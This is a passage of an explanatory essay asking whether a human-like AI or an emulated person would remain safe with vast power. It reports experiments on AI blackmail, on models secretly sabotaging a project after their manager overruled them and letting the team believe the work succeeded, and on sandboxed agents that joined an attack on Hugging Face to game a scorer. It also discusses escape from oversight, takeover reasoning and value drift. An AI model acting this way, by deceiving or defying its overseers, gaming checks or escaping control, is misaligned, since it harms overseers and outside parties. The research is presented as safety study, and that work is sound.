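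To fix the problem, the company trained a model on examples of an AI behaving well in similar tests, but this reduced the rate of bad behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values and ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. The company got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which an AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that behaved better before further training also continued to behave better than the others during it.

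So explaining the reasons for good conduct worked better than only demonstrating it, as we might expect if the training shapes a whole character. By contrast, reasoning had little detectable effect on the behaviour of the ethicists Schwitzgebel and Rust studied, but those ethicists already had settled characters and appetites. A perfect score on a well-known test is also limited evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to zero blackmail after training on similar tests, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those tests. Anthropic accepts that its methods can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

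Some models from other companies still do badly on broader tests. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios. Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 36.3% of runs on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 33.1%, while OpenAI's GPT models had moderately low rates. Models tended to misbehave most when their survival or goals were threatened, although there were too few scenarios to be sure. When there was neither a threat nor an opportunity to misbehave, the scores were close to zero. An agent that hated people would presumably do some harm even without a threat. The copy would nearly always have the opportunity, so if it behaved like these models, whether it misbehaved would depend largely on whether it felt threatened.

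### Disobedience out of concern

Some of the newest misbehaviour starts from what looks like kindness. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model working on a fictional AI project that is about to remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. The first model has objected that this would stop the other from saying that it withdraws its consent, but its manager has overruled it.

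Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 runs, and in 11 of those it did so secretly, letting the team believe the work had gone as planned. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but each blocked or changed the work without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs and told the team. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped a businessman mislead his investors, but in one run it discovered what he was doing, disobeyed his orders and warned the investors.

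These models acted against the people in charge of them to protect someone else, as human social drives would sometimes lead a person to do. Most people would approve of the warning to the investors. But if a powerful agent cared about other AIs as much as about humans, its concern could bring it into conflict with a great many humans, as the copy's concern for insects might.

The numbers are rough. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce striking failures, and they adjusted this one mainly while testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so ranking the models by it would be unfair. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out occasional interference. By the formula used earlier for volunteers, a model that secretly interfered 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a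 test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

### An attack without hostility

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks, many of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined why the agents did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

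An analysis covered the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Ninety-seven expressed an interest in the program that would score their work, and for about 60 this was the main motive. They hoped to learn how to get a passing score on a task they couldn't do. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The analysis lists seven kinds of motive, and none is hostility towards Hugging Face or people in general. The agents had also misunderstood the scoring, and were trying to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

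The attack is therefore an example of harm without hostility, much like the fur traders' harm to the sea mink as a species. The agents also showed some loyalty, or an imitation of it. Twenty-one of the 100 gave helping other agents as a reason, and some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts seldom stopped them. One went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it", a reason similar to those in Browning's account of the policemen in Poland. Only a handful of agents considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

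This is uncomfortably close to the case of a million copies that treat each other as their group and humans as outsiders. But a researcher suggested to the investigators that the agents might have cooperated because they were trained to work together, which wouldn't require anything like human loyalty. The motives are also uncertain, because other AI agents did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it closely. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal everything that influences it. Still, the agents in the attack wrote out their reasons at great length and seldom seemed to be hiding anything from humans, so strong hostility would probably have left some trace.

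### Training a model to treat others like itself

Some researchers have tried to give models something closer to human concern for others. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on studies finding that people who have done extremely altruistic things show more overlap than usual between how their brains represent themselves and others, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain. The researchers wanted to increase this kind of overlap in language models, hoping to make them more honest.

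They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model itself wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The training reduces

D = average of (a_self − a_other)²

where a_self and a_other are the strengths of the same internal signal when the model reads each sentence. With invented strengths of 2 and 5 for the first sentence and 4 and 1 for the second, D is (4 + 16)/2, or 10. The lower D gets, the more similarly the model processes the two sentences.

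The test was a story in which the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks which room it is in, and the model deceives him if it points to the room with a cheap object instead. The researchers also tested the trained models on a treasure hunt and an escape from a locked room. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training.

| Model | Burglar story | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
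|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 99.7 | 98.8 → 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 6.6 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 → 2.7 | 99.6 → 0 | 100 → 0.5 |

Asking the models to be honest to Bob made almost no difference. After the training, the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, two of the models always correctly said where Bob would think it was, and the third did so 95% of the time. The training slightly lowered the two larger models' scores on a general test of ability.

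These effects are large, but all three stories are about telling someone where to find something, and the smallest model hardly improved in one of them. For Gemma, the researchers' usual measure of overlap didn't change, and they found an increase only when they measured a different part of the network. This makes it less certain that overlap caused the honesty. The models were also much weaker than today's.

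Even if the method works as intended, a model can be honest with Bob without caring about him. In the burglar story, telling Bob the truth helps him steal. Training a model to represent others more as it represents itself might supply the first step of sympathy in Byrnes's account, but spite starts with the same step, since a torturer needs a good idea of how his victim feels. Carauleanu and colleagues measured deception, so their results don't show whether the trained models would be any less willing to let Bob die.

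## Whether evidence about humans carries over to a far more capable agent

Nearly everyone in the evidence so far, from toddlers to dictators, had to worry about what other people could do to them. It is hard to know how much of that evidence applies to the pharmacist's copy, which doesn't have to worry about this.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, writes that an AI's decision to seize power depends on how satisfied it is with what it could get without seizing power, how strongly it objects to the methods, how much it fears failure and how much it wants the power. The same is true of a person. Becoming vastly more capable removes the fear of failure, but it doesn't obviously change the rest. People who think evidence about humans carries over expect a decent person's objections to killing to stay about as strong.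 People who disagree think these objections depend on that fear, even if this isn't apparent, or would weaken over centuries of thought.

Whether companies will build AI with human-like drives at all is a separate dispute. The two disputes are easy to confuse because someone who expects AI to be unlike humans may predict the same catastrophe as someone who wouldn't trust any human with great power.

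### Whether decency depends on the chance of getting caught

Byrnes debates this question with himself in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, because getting caught is possible, even if unlikely. A superintelligence could plan lies that nobody could detect, so the thought of exposure would not hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward makes people of similar power cooperate because they can shame each other, but it does little to protect anyone at the mercy of a much stronger agent.

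The optimist answers that Byrnes prides himself on being honest and mainly fears falling short of that, which can happen even in private.

A simple formula shows why it is hard to tell who is right. Suppose a person refrains from doing something wrong if

qS + v > g

where q is the chance of getting caught, S is how bad that would be, v is how much she would mind even if nobody ever knew, and g is what she would gain. If S is 100 and g is 5, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to stop her, whatever v is. A woman with a v of 20 and a woman with a v of 1 could therefore behave identically all their lives. For the copy, q is close to zero and only v matters. The pharmacist's good record doesn't tell us how large her v is.

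The pessimist's second argument is that v itself needs regular reinforcement. People may act from private pride for a while, but their judgment and behavior tend to deteriorate if they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, the optimist thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence. Lee also had to win elections, and his government detained opponents without trial. The optimist also suggests that engineers might find whatever makes people need this reinforcement and adjust it in an AI. That might help with a designed machine, but an emulation would have the same need as a human unless somebody edited it.

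Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, depending on how the agent acquired them. He gives the example of Bob, who is proud of knowing about wine. Bob may have learned about wine because his friends admire people who know about it. Or he may love wine, which leads him to admire other wine lovers and then to take pride in being one.

Byrnes thinks the second route is safer for an AI. An agent that learns honesty by seeking the approval of someone called Hugh may find that its successes have only Hugh's approval in common, and so learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest. Byrnes traces his own honesty to the second route, since he has always hated feeling confused and loved working things out. He thinks compassion can develop in a similar way, because everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, and many then take pride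 in being compassionate.

This is somewhat encouraging in the pharmacist's case. Her copy would no longer need compassionate people around it, but would start with the pride she had already formed. Byrnes leans towards thinking that such pride doesn't rest on a mistaken belief that a more intelligent agent would correct, though he is still quite uncertain about how it works. Nobody could easily tell from talking to the pharmacist which route she had taken, and she might not know herself.

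Caution is a poor substitute for this kind of decency. Byrnes points out that a ruthless agent afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan. One commenter on his post is more hopeful about cautious agents. Suppose an agent values failure at 0, a comfortable life alongside humans at 90 and control of everything at 100. It should try to take control only if its chance of success is above 90%. An agent that valued the comfortable life at 1 would try at any chance above 1%. The pharmacist, who has no use for four galaxies, is probably closer to the first agent. But the copy's chance of success is nearly 100%, so caution would restrain it very little. Byrnes adds that a cautious AI that feared a dangerous rival might escape and deal with the rival itself, because that would work better than advising humans.

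The copy might also expect to be weak again one day. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* proposes that a superior being would treat inferior beings well in the hope that its own successors would treat it the same way. The paper expresses high confidence in this principle but offers no empirical evidence. The hope is reasonable only if the successors find out how the copy behaved and care about it. If the copy could prevent anyone from building a successor, it would not need this hope, and it might see humans as the most likely to build one.

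### Virtues and goals

Suppose the copy still refuses to lie or kill when nobody could catch it. It will also have goals for the world, such as less disease, and these could conflict with its refusals.

Carlsmith distinguishes refusing to do something from wanting it to happen as little as possible. Someone who refuses to lie won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, but someone who wants to minimize lying will. With killing, this difference could decide whether humanity survives. Everyone dies eventually, so an agent that wanted the fewest possible deaths could achieve this by killing all eight billion people before they had any more children. An agent that refuses to kill would not do this, even if it found no flaw in the reasoning. Most people seem to be more like the second agent, which may be why so few act on the arguments for a benevolent world-exploder.

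An agent that wants a result but refuses to use one method may switch to the most similar method it doesn't object to, which AI researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. The copy might refuse to poison anyone but persuade people to stop having children, or decide not to repair a failing power station. The pharmacist's conscience covers the ways a pharmacist could hurt people. Her copy could think of thousands of others that she has no feelings about, so its conscience might fail to protect people even if it had not weakened.

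Byrnes's pessimist fears that goals will gradually override virtues in this way. The optimist had answered that an agent with foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove. The pessimist objects that this is inconsistent, because virtues were supposed to make the agent gentle by leading it to ignore consequences, but the agent must now consider consequences for its virtues to protect people. The optimist replies that people care about the story of their lives, so an agent could be proud of both treating people well today and helping to bring about a good future, as parts of one story.

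The pessimist points out that the two parts will sometimes conflict, and the optimist admits that nothing guarantees a good result. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but could still occur in practice. A life story can also make killing easier. Pride in one's story protects others only if the story can't present murder as heroic, and the heart surgeon who joined the attack on the Tokyo subway could presumably have told himself that he was still saving people.

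### A thousand years of reflection

Anything that wears down slowly in a person could wear down quickly in the copy. Suppose the copy's private objection to harming people (v) needs reminders from others, and without them loses 1% of its strength in each subjective year. After n years, the share left is

0.99ⁿ

Half of it would be gone after 69 years, which is about 25 days of calendar time. After a calendar year, only 0.004% would be left. The 1% figure is hypothetical, and there may be no loss at all, but we couldn't detect a loss this slow by watching the pharmacist for a few months. Running the copy at ordinary speed most of the time would help, and so would giving it friends who could keep up with it.

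Values can also drift without weakening, but even a modest tendency to return to the old values would greatly limit the drift. If each subjective decade moves the copy's values by about 1 unit in a random direction, their typical distance from where they started is √n units after n decades, or 10 units after a thousand years. If the copy also undoes a tenth of the total change every decade, the typical distance never exceeds about 2.3 units, however long the copy runs.

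An agent that cares about people has a reason to keep caring about them. madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, a Greek article about a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, reports his argument that most superintelligent, caring AI "mothers" would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is Bostrom's point about agents preserving their goals, applied to a kind agent. Byrnes similarly thinks that human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, and that a single powerful agent could plan ahead to keep the values it thought important.

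However, this argument applies only to changes that the agent recognizes as bad. People rarely notice their values changing at the time, and they usually approve of the change later because they judge it by their new values. A copy that had stopped caring about strangers might see its former concern as something it had outgrown.

Byrnes describes a dilemma over whether to fix some of an agent's values permanently, such as the belief that torture is bad. Fixing them rules out some moral progress and makes the agent brittle when its understanding of the world changes, but if we leave them free to change, we can't predict what it will eventually want. He finds both options unacceptable, but leans towards the second, because that is how people live now.

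He sees a similar problem with gut reactions. If the copy kept learning from experience what feels good or horrible, new technology could distort what it learned. Artificial companions with lovely faces and voices, for example, might win its affection more reliably than real people. If it stopped learning, its old reactions might no longer fit its understanding of the world. The pharmacist feels horror at the thought of a person dying. If the copy came to think of people as patterns of information, and had backups of those patterns, it might feel no horror at destroying their bodies.

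Byrnes thinks an agent could reach this point through philosophy, without any new technology. He quotes the writer Wei Dai, who observed that someone who loses faith in God still lives in a world of people and objects, whereas someone who comes to see only microscopic particles has to rethink nearly everything. Many physicists who believe that people are made of particles still love their children. This is only mildly reassuring, because no physicist has thought about the question for a thousand years, as a far more capable agent might.

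### Whether good people would make safe emulations

*3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, argues that uploading people would be more dangerous than building AI from scratch unless we first knew how to align AI with human interests. Some people hope instead that emulations could be a safe alternative. The essay says that a properly aligned agent would have no selfish desires and would protect itself only to keep helping people, which is not true of even a very good mother. Societies need locks and police because people are not aligned with each other, and the essay concludes that an emulation of even the best person would not be safe with superhuman power.

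The pharmacist fails this standard, but so does everyone else, and failing it doesn't make anyone want humanity dead. The essay says that most people have a conscience and are not as badly misaligned as a paperclip maker. Its main concern is dictatorship. It says virtual palaces probably wouldn't satisfy an emulated dictator, who would also want admiration and the power to make others live as he thought they should. Dictators also rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. These are good reasons not to put the copy in charge, but a dictator who wants admiration needs other people alive to provide it.

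An emulation with good morals also has to stay more intelligent than those with worse morals. In the essay's example, someone who has raised her own IQ to 1,000 is helpless if a person with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. This competition would push the emulation to alter its own mind, perhaps by vastly enlarging its memory or removing emotions that slowed it down. After enough changes, evidence about humans would no longer apply to it. The essay proposes a superintelligent legal system to police the emulations, but building one would require the aligned AI that emulations were supposed to make unnecessary.

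Even an emulation that stayed kind could kill everyone by accident, for example in a physics experiment. Suppose it lives a thousand subjective years per calendar year and has a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake in each subjective year. The risk is about 0.1% in the first calendar year and reaches 63% after a thousand calendar years. If the emulation instead halved its chance of a mistake every subjective century, the total risk would never exceed about 0.02%. Greater intelligence should make the emulation more careful, but it would also let it attempt more dangerous things. This risk doesn't depend on motives, so evidence that the pharmacist is kind does little to lower our estimate of it.

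### One mind or a million

An agent may be very unlikely to want humanity dead and still be dangerous if there are many like it. If each of N agents independently has a chance p of forming the motive, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a million agents and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the chance of at least one such agent is about 63%. If p is one in ten million, it is about 10%, and if p is one in a hundred thousand, it is above 99.99%. Nobody knows p even to within a factor of a thousand, so we can't use the formula to decide how worried to be. But it does show that a reassuring fact about almost everyone is not enough to rule out an exception in a large group.

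Copies of one mind are not independent, so if the motive depends entirely on the mind, a million copies of the pharmacist either all have it or all lack it. The table compares this with copying more than one person, assuming each person has a one-in-a-million chance of having the motive.

| Agents | Chance that at least one has the motive | Number with the motive if any have it |
|---|---|---|
| One million copies of one person | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
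| 1,000 copies each of 1,000 people | 0.1% | usually 1,000 |
| One copy each of a million people | 63% | usually 1 or 2 |

Every row has an average of one agent with the motive. Copying a single person looks much safer, but if that person has the motive, no other agent can oppose the copies. In the last row, the agent with the motive would usually face almost a million others who wanted to stop it. If they stopped 99% of such attempts, the chance of a successful attempt would fall from 63% to about 1%. To do that, they would have to be roughly as capable as the attacker and notice in time. If killing everyone is much easier than protecting them, a million different minds are more dangerous than a million copies of one person.

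Real copies would fall somewhere in between. One copy might spend a century reading about famines while another studied music, and a motive that depended on experience could arise in only one of them. But if an argument for ending humanity persuaded one copy of the pharmacist, it would probably persuade many of the rest, since they would start with the same temperament and memories. Different people who talk to each other aren't fully independent either, as sects and political movements show.

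### Whether the copy would resent its owners

A human-like agent might also turn against people because they mistreated it. *3. Uploading* expects emulations to get upset, as anyone would, if people treat them as slaves or second-class citizens. It recommends giving them human rights, with one vote per original person regardless of the number of copies. This would give some protection against the kind of grievance that made Haiti's revolution so bloody, but a copy that shared one vote with a million others might still feel underrepresented.

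In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines the relationship from the stronger agent's side, through short memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, a man building a bridge for his colony hears a cry and runs to attack an anteater with his spear, thinking little of his own safety. In another, the humans discover that a fungus is killing the ants. They could develop a treatment, but they are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognize, so they lead infected ants away and watch many colonies collapse.

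Conitzer argues that beings like ants could not give sensible instructions to beings like us. He assumes that the humans serve willingly and leaves aside whether they should, so his stories don't test whether such servants would feel resentment. But he expects readers to lament the humans' position, which suggests how an ordinary person would feel in it. A human-like servant who could cure the fungus would also have a kinder reason to rebel than resentment. The pharmacist would find it unbearable to watch people die because her overseers didn't understand a medicine, and her copy might escape control to save them.

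The copy's speed would make its position worse. If its overseers met once a week to consider its requests, it would experience about 19 years between meetings. Carlsmith observes that humans generally resist anyone who tries to kill or brainwash them, but aren't trying to wipe out humanity. Overseers who could switch off the copy or edit its values would be asking it to accept something almost no human would accept. A commenter on *3. Uploading* suggests editing and monitoring an emulation to make it safer, but admits this would amount to enslaving and experimenting on something like a human mind.

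Resentment is usually directed at particular people, and most humans would have had no part in running the copy. The copy's resentment would become a motive to exterminate humanity only if it blamed humans in general or feared that any survivors would try to regain control. The makers of a designed AI could perhaps avoid the problem by building it to enjoy serving, like the humans in Conitzer's stories. But an AI that didn't mind being owned would be less human-like, so we could infer less about its kindness from how people behave.

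### Whether AI will be human-like at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the AI that companies are building will not be human-like. Natural selection favoured people who left the most descendants, but people came to want friendship, music and sweet food, and they use contraception. Human kindness is another odd result of that process, and it arose in creatures with particular brains who lived in small groups and needed each other. Companies train AI in a completely different way, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce different odd results. In Carlsmith's summary of their argument, the AI ends up with a tangle of alien drives, most wants a world that humans would find worthless, and becomes powerful enough to create it.

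This argument is about how agents get their values, and it gives no reason to think that the copy lacks kindness, since the copy inherits the results of human evolution. A broader version, which does apply to the copy, holds that if an agent pursues even slightly wrong values with enormous power, the result will be nearly worthless to everyone else. The pharmacist's values differ slightly from her neighbours', so her copy might reshape the world in ways they would hate. But her values include respect for what her neighbours want, which would make that less likely.

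Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think AI training should be compared to a child's learning, which it resembles much more than it resembles evolution. A child learns values within one lifetime from experience and inborn rewards, whereas natural selection acts on genes over many generations. Children's learning has also happened billions of times, while human evolution happened once. Although the inborn rewards are crude, most children come to care about particular people, not just the pleasant feelings those people give them. Turner adds that an agent that acquires a value early in training has a reason to steer its later learning to preserve that value.

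This is a good reason to study how people learn values, but almost all those billions of children had similar inborn drives and grew up among humans. The studies of callous children suggest that when the drives are weaker, the same kind of learning can produce someone who cares much less about others. Turner and Pope's comparison therefore supports the hope that training can produce lasting concern for others, but it doesn't show that the rewards companies use now will do so.

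Carlsmith thinks AI may well be alien but needn't be human-like to be safe. He notes that language models learn from human writing and so acquire concepts such as honesty early, whereas natural selection never gave our ancestors a concept of genetic fitness. The models may still have strange motives. But image-recognition systems are reliable enough for many uses, even though they also make mistakes that no human would make. An AI that followed instructions would be safe if it refused to seize power in the situations it actually met, even if its reasons for refusing were strange.

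Carlsmith also answers a claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that an AI with many desires will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, and so will always want more resources. He replies that such an AI may still not try to take over, because its objections to doing so and its fear of failure could outweigh the desire. The same is true of people, many of whom have unlimited desires but never try to take over the world. But the reply is weakest for an agent that can't fail, since it has no failure to fear. Carlsmith mainly hopes to make AIs of intermediate ability safe so that they can help with later ones, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on much more capable AIs with alien motives to refuse power.

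Geoffrey Hinton proposes giving AI a human drive. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he wants AIs to care more about us than about themselves, and thinks only such AIs could protect us from rogue ones. He calls the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that he wants this care to last even if AIs can change their own programming, but adds that nobody has a reliable way to ensure this.

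Goertzel also wants AI to care about humanity. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan (2026) quotes him describing the AI agents that broke out of their tests that summer as amoral rather than evil. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent computer scientist, criticized "doomerism" on a panel with Hinton, but objecting to frightening predictions doesn't show that maternal instincts would fail. LeCun regards Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own.

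A more serious difficulty is that mothers make most decisions for their babies. This is safe because babies grow up, but one of Hinton's slides described humans as having "rather limited potential". In one of Conitzer's memoirs, humans spread across the galaxy to protect the ants but never let the ants leave Earth, because the humans regard the ant hill as sacred. A superintelligent mother might protect and confine people in the same way.

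In another memoir, the humans enjoy saving ants from anteaters so much that they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. Some ants die before the humans can kill the anteaters. The humans are sad about each death but keep running the farms.
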